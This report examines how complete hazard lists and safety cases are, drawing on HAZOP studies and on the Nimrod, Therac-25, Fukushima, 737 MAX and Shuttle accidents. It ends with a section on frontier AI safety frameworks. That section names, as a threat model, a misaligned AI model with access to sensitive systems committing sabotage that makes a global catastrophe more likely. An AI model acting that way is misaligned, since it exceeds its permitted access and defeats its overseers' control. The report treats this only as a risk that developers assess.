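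The same assumption affects plans to search repeatedly. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* supposes, for the sake of argument, that each study finds 95 per cent of hazardous events. A second, independent study would then leave 0.25 per cent unfound. In the example above, each team finds half of the 100 hazards. Two independent searches would leave 25 unfound, but the actual searches leave 41. The article sensibly recommends searching in different ways as well as more than once.

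Two teams that use the same method may be especially prone to missing the same hazards. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most standard safety tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. If so, the two teams could agree almost perfectly and both miss a whole class of hazards.

### Two contractors and one set of requirements

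Caseley and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to try the method. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and the Ministry's auditors had access to both hazard logs. One auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase, and another compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

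At the midpoint, the logs also covered some optional enhancements that the Ministry later abandoned, so the paper gives figures with and without them.

| | Midpoint, with enhancements | Midpoint, without | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
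| Estimated share found by contractor 1 | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated share found by contractor 2 | 48% | 49% | 87.5% |

Halfway through, each contractor had apparently found between half and two thirds of the hazards, and 12 to 20 were missing from both lists. By the end, each had found more than 85 per cent, and the estimate implies that less than one hazard was missing from both.

The final result is encouraging, but the estimate of less than one missing hazard deserves little weight. Caseley and colleagues stress that matching hazards is a matter of judgement, and the auditors had the most difficulty when one entry corresponded to several in the other list. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55, with four hazards missing from both lists. Different auditors also made the midpoint and final comparisons, so some of the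 improvement could come from the second auditor accepting matches more readily.

Independence is also doubtful. Caseley and colleagues list the shared requirements, the single standard, the similar staff and the almost equal effort (344 and 350 hours on related tasks) as reasons for confidence. These similarities make the comparison of the two contractors fairer, but they also make it more likely that both overlooked the same hazards, which the formula cannot detect.

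Comparing the two logs directly gives a sturdier finding, because it needs no formula. At the end of the phase, contractor 1's log lacked six hazards that contractor 2 had listed, and contractor 2's lacked five that contractor 1 had listed. Different designs explain some of the discrepancies, but others look like oversights, such as one contractor's omission of excessive vibration and the other's omission of inadequate ventilation. The safety engineers were experienced and competing for a contract, and the Ministry's assessor judged that both contractors had exceeded its minimum safety requirement. A reviewer who saw only one log would have had no obvious reason to suspect a gap. The Ministry later told the winner about some of the potential omissions in its log.

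Caseley and colleagues conclude from this case and some earlier work that finding 85 or 86 per cent of hazards early in a project "may not be an unreasonable result". They also note that this is one case study.

### Disagreement over severity

The contractors disagreed about severity even where they agreed that a hazard existed. Of the 35 hazards both identified, they gave 23 the same severity. Seven ratings differed by one level, three by two levels, and two by three levels. In those last two cases, one contractor considered the accident negligible and the other catastrophic.

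Caseley and colleagues found a reasonable explanation for most of the larger differences. For instance, one design used more toxic materials than the other, so the same hazard really was worse. A reviewer therefore can't apply one design's severity rating to another, and the 12 mismatches don't mean that engineers get severity wrong a third of the time. Comparing ratings is still an easy way to find the entries that need a second look.

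A single hazard's rating can greatly change severity-weighted coverage. Suppose the weights rise tenfold with each level, from 1 for negligible to 1,000 for catastrophic. A case has evidence for nine hazards rated critical, with a weight of 100 each, but no evidence for a tenth hazard. If the tenth hazard is negligible, coverage is 900 out of 901, or 99.9 per cent. If it is catastrophic, coverage is 900 out of 1,900, or 47 per cent. The contractors' ratings were that far apart for two of their 35 shared hazards. A reviewer should therefore ask who rated the hazards that lack evidence, and recalculate coverage with each of them rated one level higher.

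### Comparing hazard lists with real accidents

Both contractors relied partly on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design section by section and uses guide words to think of deviations, such as "less flow" in a pipe, and their causes and consequences. The process industries have used the method for decades, so researchers have tested it more than most such methods.

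Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested HAZOP and a method for analysing work safety. Parallel teams analysed the same object, to see whether they agreed. Suokas then compared each method's results with hazards found by other methods, to measure what he called coverage, and with information about actual accidents, to measure what he called validity. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP scored 89 per cent for coverage and 71 per cent for validity.

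Coverage here means the share of hazards found among those the method was designed to look for, not the amount of evidence about controls. The 89 per cent therefore leaves out any hazard outside HAZOP's search pattern. Accidents can also arise from those hazards, which may be one reason why the validity figure is lower, at 71 per cent. The validity figure is more relevant to a reviewer who wants to know what a list has missed.

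Some results in Caseley and colleagues' summary are more worrying than the averages. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so a team's experience is weaker evidence of a complete list than one might hope. In another, the analysis missed over 40 per cent of one subsystem's hazards, so average coverage can look respectable even when part of the system was searched badly.

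Suokas and Pyy (1988) made a larger comparison in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, using 51 descriptions of incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that HAZOP or one of three other methods, applied in a plant-wide analysis, would have identified 55 per cent of the contributors to these incidents. The share was 66 per cent for physical causes, 49 per cent for human ones and 33 per cent for those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

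The people who made these judgements were assessing hypothetical analyses and already knew what had gone wrong, so hindsight could easily make a method look better than it is. The breakdown by type is probably more useful than the total. If a hazard log consists almost entirely of component failures, a reviewer has good reason to ask about maintenance, staffing and instructions.

#### The claim that teams find about half

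*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) makes a stronger claim. It says that studies that check after an incident whether anyone had predicted the scenario commonly find that only half of the important scenarios were predicted. Suokas and Pyy's 55 per cent fits this description. A companion article, *Is HAZOP a Reliable Tool?* (Park, Rogers and Pasman, 2018), cites two other likely sources for this claim, a review by Kaszniak of accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board had investigated and a comparison of methods by the engineer R. J. MacGregor.

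In Kaszniak's review of 21 major accidents, the most frequent deficiency was a failure to identify credible causes in the hazard analysis. This is a good reason to worry about hazard lists, but it can't show how often teams succeed in identifying hazards, because a sample of accidents leaves out the hazards that teams found and controlled. Suppose a team finds 90 of a plant's 100 hazards and eliminates all 90. Every later accident will come from the other ten, so an investigator who looks only at accidents will conclude that the team found nothing.

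*Results Matter* (MacGregor, 2016) compares HAZOPs of three oil and gas facilities with results from a rival method, Process Flow Failure Modes, which examines the effects of each component failing in turn. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes of possible accidents, 49 per cent as many as the rival method's 1,682.

That is not the same as finding 49 per cent of them. For the largest facility, a coking unit, MacGregor also matched the two lists. The HAZOP listed 688 causes, 47 per cent as many as the rival method's 1,470. But 1,024 of the 1,470 had no match in the HAZOP, so it had found only 446 of them, or about 30 per cent. The rival method had missed 95 of the HAZOP's 688. Capture-recapture is not much help in estimating the total here, because many entries on one list correspond to a single entry on the other. Counting matched entries on the longer list gives an overlap of 446 and an estimated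 total of about 2,270, while counting them on the shorter list gives an overlap of 593 and a total of about 1,710.

MacGregor advocates the rival method and chose how to apply it, so the counts call for some caution. They also concern causes, most of which are unimportant. MacGregor's rough guess is that one in ten missed causes could lead to a release of hazardous material and that one in ten of those lacks adequate safeguards, which would make only about one missed cause in a hundred a serious gap. Nobody measured what share of the risk the HAZOPs had missed.

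"About half" is therefore a loose summary of studies that counted different things, such as contributors to incidents in one and causes on a worksheet in another. A reviewer can fairly infer that one competent HAZOP is weak evidence of a complete list, but it would be a mistake to double the delivery company's hazard list because of this figure.

### A distillation unit that five searches examined

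Taylor and colleagues followed a single hazard list for longer than most researchers. They analysed a small distillation unit for Grindsted Products, a Danish chemical company, while engineers were designing and building it. They began with a HAZOP, then did an action error analysis, in which they considered what would happen if an operator performed each step too early, too late, in the wrong direction and so on. They then went through a list of accident phenomena drawn from about 2,000 case histories, and finished with a safety officer's checks.

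The searches identified about 200 significant sources of hazard in the diagrams. The first two methods found 99 per cent of them. Three people then spent twenty minutes on the list of accident phenomena and found one more potential hazard, which brought the total to 99.5 per cent. The safety officer's checks found the rest. A reviewer who saw only these results could reasonably have concluded that the search was finished.

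When the company built and tested the unit, it found about twenty more hazards that no one could have found in the diagrams. One was a drain that would have sent a jet of hot water against another pipe and splashed the operator. The analyses done on paper had found about 90 per cent of the hazards known by the end of testing. Treating that figure as the share of all hazards assumes that no others remained, and Taylor and colleagues called their report interim because only years of operation could show how well they had done.

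So a falling number of new hazards shows that one kind of search has few hazards left to find, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because a different kind of search may immediately find more.

The tests also exposed a hazard that the team had identified in general terms but not fully solved. A single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The solution was incomplete because the action sheet was ambiguous and other safety changes had made the problem look smaller. This hazard counts as one of more than 200, but its share of the risk could have been far larger because methanol fire was the plant's main danger. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse its solutions again after adopting them, which is also good advice for anyone reporting the share of hazards closed.

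### Evidence that a list is nearly complete

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks, "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, "how do you know?" In Ladkin's view, analysts cannot answer these questions with common methods such as HAZOP.

A hazard analysis can be complete in a narrower sense. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, objects to the claim that completeness is impossible, because any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness. Taylor and colleagues' action error analysis is an example. An action can go wrong in only a limited number of ways, so a team can work through all of them for every step in the operating procedure, which makes the analysis complete relative to that procedure. The team analysing the distillation unit still overlooked one dangerous action, because the procedure they analysed did not include recovery after a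 stoppage. A company that claims relative completeness should state what the claim covers, and a reviewer should spend most of the available time examining what falls just outside it.

Reviewers should next ask for records of the search. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and found three levels of record-keeping. Some operators recorded only the items that required action. Others also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with, and others made an entry for every guide word, even where the team had found nothing. Only the fullest records let a reviewer tell whether the team answered a question or skipped it. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records substantially undermine outside checks on quality, but noted that a well-recorded study is not necessarily a good one.

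With full records, a reviewer can look for known types of omission. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) reproduces a list of 17 sources of error in HAZOPs, including outdated drawings, neglect of the company's own incident history, and failure to consider start-up and shutdown, human factors or external events such as earthquakes. For the delivery vehicle, a reviewer could check the log for charging, towing, washing and software updates. If none of them appears, the hazard list is probably incomplete, whatever the coverage percentage.

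A fresh search by a second team is stronger evidence, particularly if the team uses a different method and includes people with different experience. The company should publish both lists and show which hazards match, because the hazards that only one team found are more informative than the estimated total. If the second team makes a real effort and finds no serious new hazards, that is some evidence that the first team didn't miss any. The evidence is weaker if both teams worked from the same drawings, so somebody should also inspect the vehicle itself.

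The company can also test its list against accidents that the team has not seen. Suppose a reviewer draws 60 incidents at random from the records of similar vehicles, and the list already includes the hazards behind all 60. With 95 per cent confidence, the list then misses the hazards behind no more than about 3/60, or 5 per cent, of such incidents. Unlike most measures of completeness, this figure does not depend on how anyone divides the list. Common accidents appear more often in the sample, so the figure is closer to a share of incidents than a share of hazards. The test therefore provides almost no information about accidents too rare to be in the records, such as a battery fire in a tunnel. A new kind of system may have no comparable records.

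Experience in service has the same limitation. Rushton and colleagues warn that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not show that an offshore installation is free of the rare, serious faults that a HAZOP might reveal. Near misses accumulate faster than accidents, and Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, consider it crucial to learn from them to find scenarios that the original study overlooked. The delivery company could compare every near miss with its log. If one matched no entry, the company would have reason to add a hazard and to ask which kind of search should have found it and what else that search would find.

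## Accidents after partial safety arguments were accepted

A hazard can also cause an accident years after it was entered in the hazard log. On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed RAF Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The engineers who wrote the aircraft's safety case had listed this kind of fire as hazard H73 but had not properly assessed it.

### Nimrod XV230

The RAF had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. A cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The Society of Petroleum Engineers explains that the duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay beside a fuel tank. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) gives the temperature of the hot-air pipes as 400 degrees.

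Two later modifications made the design more dangerous. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that used hot air from the duct throughout the flight. In about 1989, it fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. During refuelling, fuel could overflow through a valve in front of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and re-enter through joints and seals.

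Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary of the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review. In it, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fire. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and next most likely from a leaking pipe coupling. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

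#### The authors and the reviewers

BAE wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. At least one hazard, H73, was in both groups. For many of the hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. Yet at handover meetings in 2004, it gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. The Review concludes that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session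 on a warm afternoon.

BAE's silence only partly explains the approval, because the gaps could be seen in its written reports. The project team did not read those reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. QinetiQ had also sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the safety case, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the result.

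Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The project team was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. George Baber, who led the project team, said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

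#### How an open hazard became a tolerable one

The project team rated the outstanding hazards after the handover and classified H73 as "Tolerable". However, Clifford-Marsh reports in the trade publication Army Technology that Baber told the inquest the hazard assessment had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". Baber thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

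The two accounts are compatible, because "improbable" is a likelihood and "Tolerable" is a level of risk. Even an explosion in flight can fall in a tolerable cell of a risk matrix if it is unlikely enough. Both accounts are also consistent with BAE having left H73 unclassified, because the project team rated it later.

The low likelihood had little basis. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* reports that the safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational Nimrods were having about one such leak a fortnight. At the estimated rate, that many leaks would take 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night.

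Other errors made the hazard look better controlled than it was. The Nimrod Safety Case stated that the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, when it had none, and that the cross-feed duct was in use only while engines were starting. A Nimrod crew could have corrected that last mistake, but very few people at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed.

The safety case did not list the overflow valve as a source of fuel for the bay, so even a good analysis of leaking couplings would have missed the route the fuel probably took in the fatal accident. Better couplings would not have stopped an overflow, but keeping hot air out of the duct would have protected the aircraft from fuel from either source. A duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*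 notes that nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

A reviewer who followed the strict view would have rightly returned BAE's reports in 2004. But a rule against open hazards would not have been enough. The project team's wrong classification of H73 was worse than none, because the hazard no longer stood out as unfinished work even though nobody had made the aircraft any safer.

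### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The danger was that a patient might receive the strong beam with no target in the way. The earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware to guard against this, but AECL relied much more on software in the Therac-25.

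AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They attributed computer errors only to faulty hardware or random disturbances.

The omission was less obvious because the computer still appeared in the fault tree. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. AECL would have needed about 300 billion error-free selections to support the first number with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone.

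In the spring of 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, twice selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The software could miss a correction made within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Both patients received fatal overdoses. The Therac-20 had the same programming error, but its hardware blew a fuse, which kept the beam from reaching the patient. This comparison is unusually good evidence that the software needed either its own analysis or an independent safeguard.

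AECL had an earlier chance to reconsider, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch mechanism and claimed that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. Even if that figure was right for the switch, it could not support a claim about the whole machine, because the analysis left out software errors. In January 1987, a different programming error caused another fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington.

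Even a reviewer who couldn't program could have found the gap by reading the fault tree's assumptions. Finding the errors themselves would have been much harder, but a reviewer could have rejected the system-wide claim without finding them, because the claim depended on leaving them out.

### Fukushima Daiichi

Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had a safety analysis for tsunamis, but its operator, TEPCO, kept a much more worrying calculation separate from it. The original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, so the plant appeared to have several metres to spare.

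Also in 2002, a Japanese government body for earthquake research warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Its managers treated this as a trial calculation, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method, and did not build defences while they waited.

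On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site. The earthquake had already cut off outside power, and the water disabled most of the emergency generators and much of the equipment that distributed their electricity. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (2015) criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures after its new calculations. TEPCO reasonably asked for a second opinion, because the earthquake model was disputed, but it kept operating the plant as though the lower tsunami estimate were correct until proven wrong. A prudent operator could have protected the generators and electrical rooms from water without first settling how large a tsunami to expect.

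The flood was a shared cause of failure for the plant's generators, so having several gave less protection than it would have if they failed independently. A tsunami that peaked slightly below ground level might have done little damage to the reactor buildings, while one a few metres higher could disable almost every source of power at once.

The approved safety analysis did not include the tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres, which TEPCO reported to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. However, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded in 2012 that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level could cause a total loss of power. At a meeting of the regulator's experts in 2009, the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO had not taken more account of a great tsunami that struck the region in 869.

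Even without knowing which tsunami estimate was right, the regulator had reason to ask TEPCO for its highest estimate and its plan if the water rose above 10 metres. TEPCO's safety analysis supported a claim only about tsunamis up to a certain height, but the regulator accepted it as grounds for operating the plant without enough evidence that higher ones were sufficiently unlikely.

### Boeing 737 MAX

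Boeing analysed the hazard that caused two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, but tested it in an unrealistically simple form. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

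Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it. Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator by reproducing how the aircraft would behave during an unintended activation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined these tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* and found that Boeing had not simulated the failures that could cause the activation, such as a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, that fault would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall, and could trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one problem to deal with, the crews of the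 two flights had to work out which of several warnings mattered while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

An assessment that depends on pilots needs evidence about how often they will succeed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew regained control after a similar fault, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, but one successful crew is very little evidence. Boeing's own tests had also given it reason to doubt that pilots would always respond in time. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

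The severity rating determined how much protection the system needed. Under US certification practice, a major failure could occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one had to be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure could be allowed to cause it. A higher rating would therefore have called into question the use of one sensor. Boeing rated the hazard before it understood the whole event, and then did less further analysis because the rating was low.

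This gap was harder to see than the one in the Therac-25 analysis. A reviewer would have found MCAS in the hazard assessment, along with a severity rating and a reference to simulator tests. The reviewer would have discovered the omission only by asking which fault had caused the activation in the simulator and what else the pilots would see and hear. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in 2019 that different groups at the regulator had received only fragments of the information about MCAS. Boeing had made the function more powerful during development, and some of the documents the regulator received did not reflect the change.

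The Safety Board recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond. A reviewer of any system that relies on human intervention could do the same by tracing the original fault through every display and alarm, then testing people under those conditions.

### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. In his appendix to the commission's report, he observed that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

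A reviewer could have challenged this figure before the accident. Feynman described a study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The safety officer who made the study thought better designs and careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA might have had reasons to expect the shuttle to be more reliable than past rockets, but a claim that it was 4,000 times more reliable needed extraordinary evidence.

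NASA later reconstructed the shuttle's risk with its own methods. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin and colleagues (2011) started with the risk model from the end of the programme and worked backwards, adding back old designs and the problems that later flights had revealed. They estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for early flights and about 1 in 90 at the end of the programme. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

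The reconstruction was done with hindsight about what had destroyed Challenger and Columbia, and its figure of 1 in 10 is a model estimate rather than a measurement. But the earlier figure of 1 in 100,000 is so much lower that it would be implausible even if the later one were substantially wrong.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger were poor evidence for the managers' estimate. If the risk was 1 in 50 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.98²⁴, or about 62 per cent. Even at a risk of 1 in 10, the chance was about 8 per cent. Hamlin and colleagues found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after accidents had made their main causes clear and NASA had dealt with those causes.

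Engineers had already seen signs of some of the missing risk. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets before a seal failed on Challenger, and pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles before foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Pennington uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance" for how organisations come to accept such warnings. Listing the seals and foam as hazards was not enough, because NASA misjudged how dangerous they were.

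#### An allowance for what the analysis missed

NASA has since developed ways to allow for risks that analysts miss or underestimate. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2015), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared early risk estimates with later experience in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation. They proposed that developers leave a margin between the calculated risk and the safety limit, based on how much estimates for comparable systems have understated the risk.

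Let K be the calculated risk, m the ratio of missing risk to calculated risk, and L the limit. The system meets the limit if:

K × (1 + m) ≤ L

For the delivery vehicle, K is 7 for H1 to H8 and L is 10, so m can be at most 3/7, or about 43 per cent. That allowance must cover H9, H10, any unlisted hazards and any underestimate of the first eight. If the true risk were twice the calculated figure, the vehicle would be well over the limit.

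This method is better than silently setting the missing risk to zero. However, someone has to choose m, and records from comparable systems may not exist. An allowance based on average past surprises could also be far too small for one exceptional hazard, such as the battery fire in a tunnel. A reviewer can reasonably use the method to demand a larger margin from a new design, but it would be a mistake to use it instead of analysing a hazard already in the log.

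### How often partial arguments fail

These inquiries, like Kaszniak's review of chemical accidents, cannot provide a failure rate for partial safety arguments because they do not count the partial arguments that reviewers accepted without any later accident.

Suppose that a share *a* of systems that had accidents had partial safety cases, and that a share *b* of all approved systems did. If each system has at most one accident, the risk for a system with a partial case, relative to one with a complete case, is:

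a(1 − b) / [b(1 − a)]

If 80 per cent of the accidents involved partial cases, *a* is 0.8. If 20 per cent of all approved systems had partial cases (*b* is 0.2), those systems were 16 times as likely as the others to have an accident. If 80 per cent of all approved systems had them, the risk was the same for both groups. Accident reports help in estimating *a* but are almost no help in estimating *b*.

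There are signs that weak safety cases are common. The Military Aviation Authority reports that people writing safety cases for British military aircraft too often collect evidence without a coherent argument linking it to the claim. It does not say how many cases have this problem, and a badly argued case may still cover every hazard. But if cases that cover only some hazards are also common, many of them must belong to systems that have not had a major accident.

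Hindsight also makes gaps look more obvious than they were. An investigator who knows how XV230 caught fire can go straight to hazard H73, but a reviewer in 2004 would have found it among many other open hazards. Investigators can search years of documents for warnings after an accident. Similar warnings may exist for systems that never fail, but nobody has a reason to look for them.

The absence of an accident is weak evidence that a system is safe. Human Factors 101 repeats the Nimrod Review's point that, on the basis of past incidents alone, Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could have been considered safe the day before they were destroyed. The Nimrod fleet had flown with the cross-feed duct for more than three decades before the fire on XV230.

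The 737 MAX gives a rough idea of how often a serious gap can remain harmless. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a correction, the MCAS problem would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. On this estimate, more than 99 per cent of the aircraft would never have crashed because of the problem, even though the risk was plainly unacceptable. The estimate depended on an assumption about how often pilots would fail to respond, so it could be wrong by a large factor.

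The 2011 tsunami allows a better comparison than most accidents because it struck several nuclear plants. It reached about 13 metres at Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa's builders had put the plant on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. At Tokai Daini, farther south, the operator had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps in response to a new tsunami estimate. It had not finished sealing the area, and water disabled one pump and the emergency generator that the pump cooled, but the other generators kept working. The incomplete protection was enough, partly because the tsunami was much smaller there.

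Airliner software has a much longer record of success. Rushby (2015) observes in *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* that developers of the most critical software must satisfy 71 objectives, and that no incidents had resulted from flaws in implementing the software. This is encouraging evidence that engineers can achieve safety without writing a complete modern safety case, but it does not measure what happens when they leave known hazards unexamined. The objectives mainly concern whether the software correctly implements its requirements, and engineers use other standards to check whether those requirements are safe. The MCAS crashes do not contradict this record, since the software did what its requirements called for.

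In a direct study, researchers would take every safety case that a regulator approved in a given period, record the gaps without knowing what happened afterwards, and then follow the systems for years. No such study seems to have been published. It would help with assessing frequent, moderate harms, but even a large one might provide little evidence about catastrophes. If 100 systems with partial cases operated for ten years without a disaster, the 95 per cent upper bound on the disaster rate would still be about three per 1,000 system-years. A regulator that wanted to rule out a rate above one per 100,000 system-years would need about 300 times as much experience.

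## What frontier AI developers' safety documents cover and leave out

Frontier AI developers publish frameworks, which set out which dangers the company will check for and how it will respond. They also publish risk reports and system cards, which give evidence about particular models. Most of these documents concentrate on a few possible catastrophes, which developers call threat models. Feakins and colleagues point out that a threat model is roughly what a safety engineer calls a hazardous event, so a reviewer can ask the same questions about it as about an entry in a hazard log.

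### How developers choose their hazards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the framework for the company's Claude models since 8 July, has thresholds for four threats:

- **Known weapons:** a model gives people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons.
- **Novel weapons:** a model replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
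- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings:** a model with access to sensitive systems commits sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. (A misaligned model acts on aims that its developer did not intend.)
- **Automated research:** models take over the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic describes the policy as "not designed to be comprehensive" and limits it to the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most.

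Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three reasons for including sabotage: it could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, it becomes plausible once models are about as capable as the company's own research scientists, and working on it now would give Anthropic early experience with problems it expects to face later. The first two reasons concern severity and likelihood, the usual criteria for ranking hazards. The third is a good reason to start a research project but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

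OpenAI's explicit criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible before the company tracks it. Most of these are sensible, but "measurable" could exclude a serious hazard just because nobody has devised a test for it. Cohere excluded nuclear risks and self-replicating models partly because research on them is immature. The delivery company could use the same reasoning to drop radio interference from its list, since it has no records of such interference.

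The table compares Anthropic's 2026 reports with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as they stood before February 2026. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind details come mainly from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Document | Hazards named | Hazards given evidence | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, February and August 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | All of them | February: each risk is low, and continued development passes a cost-benefit test. August: no rating above "low" |
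| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, several autonomy risks | None in the framework; OpenAI promises results for each tracked category at major releases | None about a particular model; the framework sets conditions for release |
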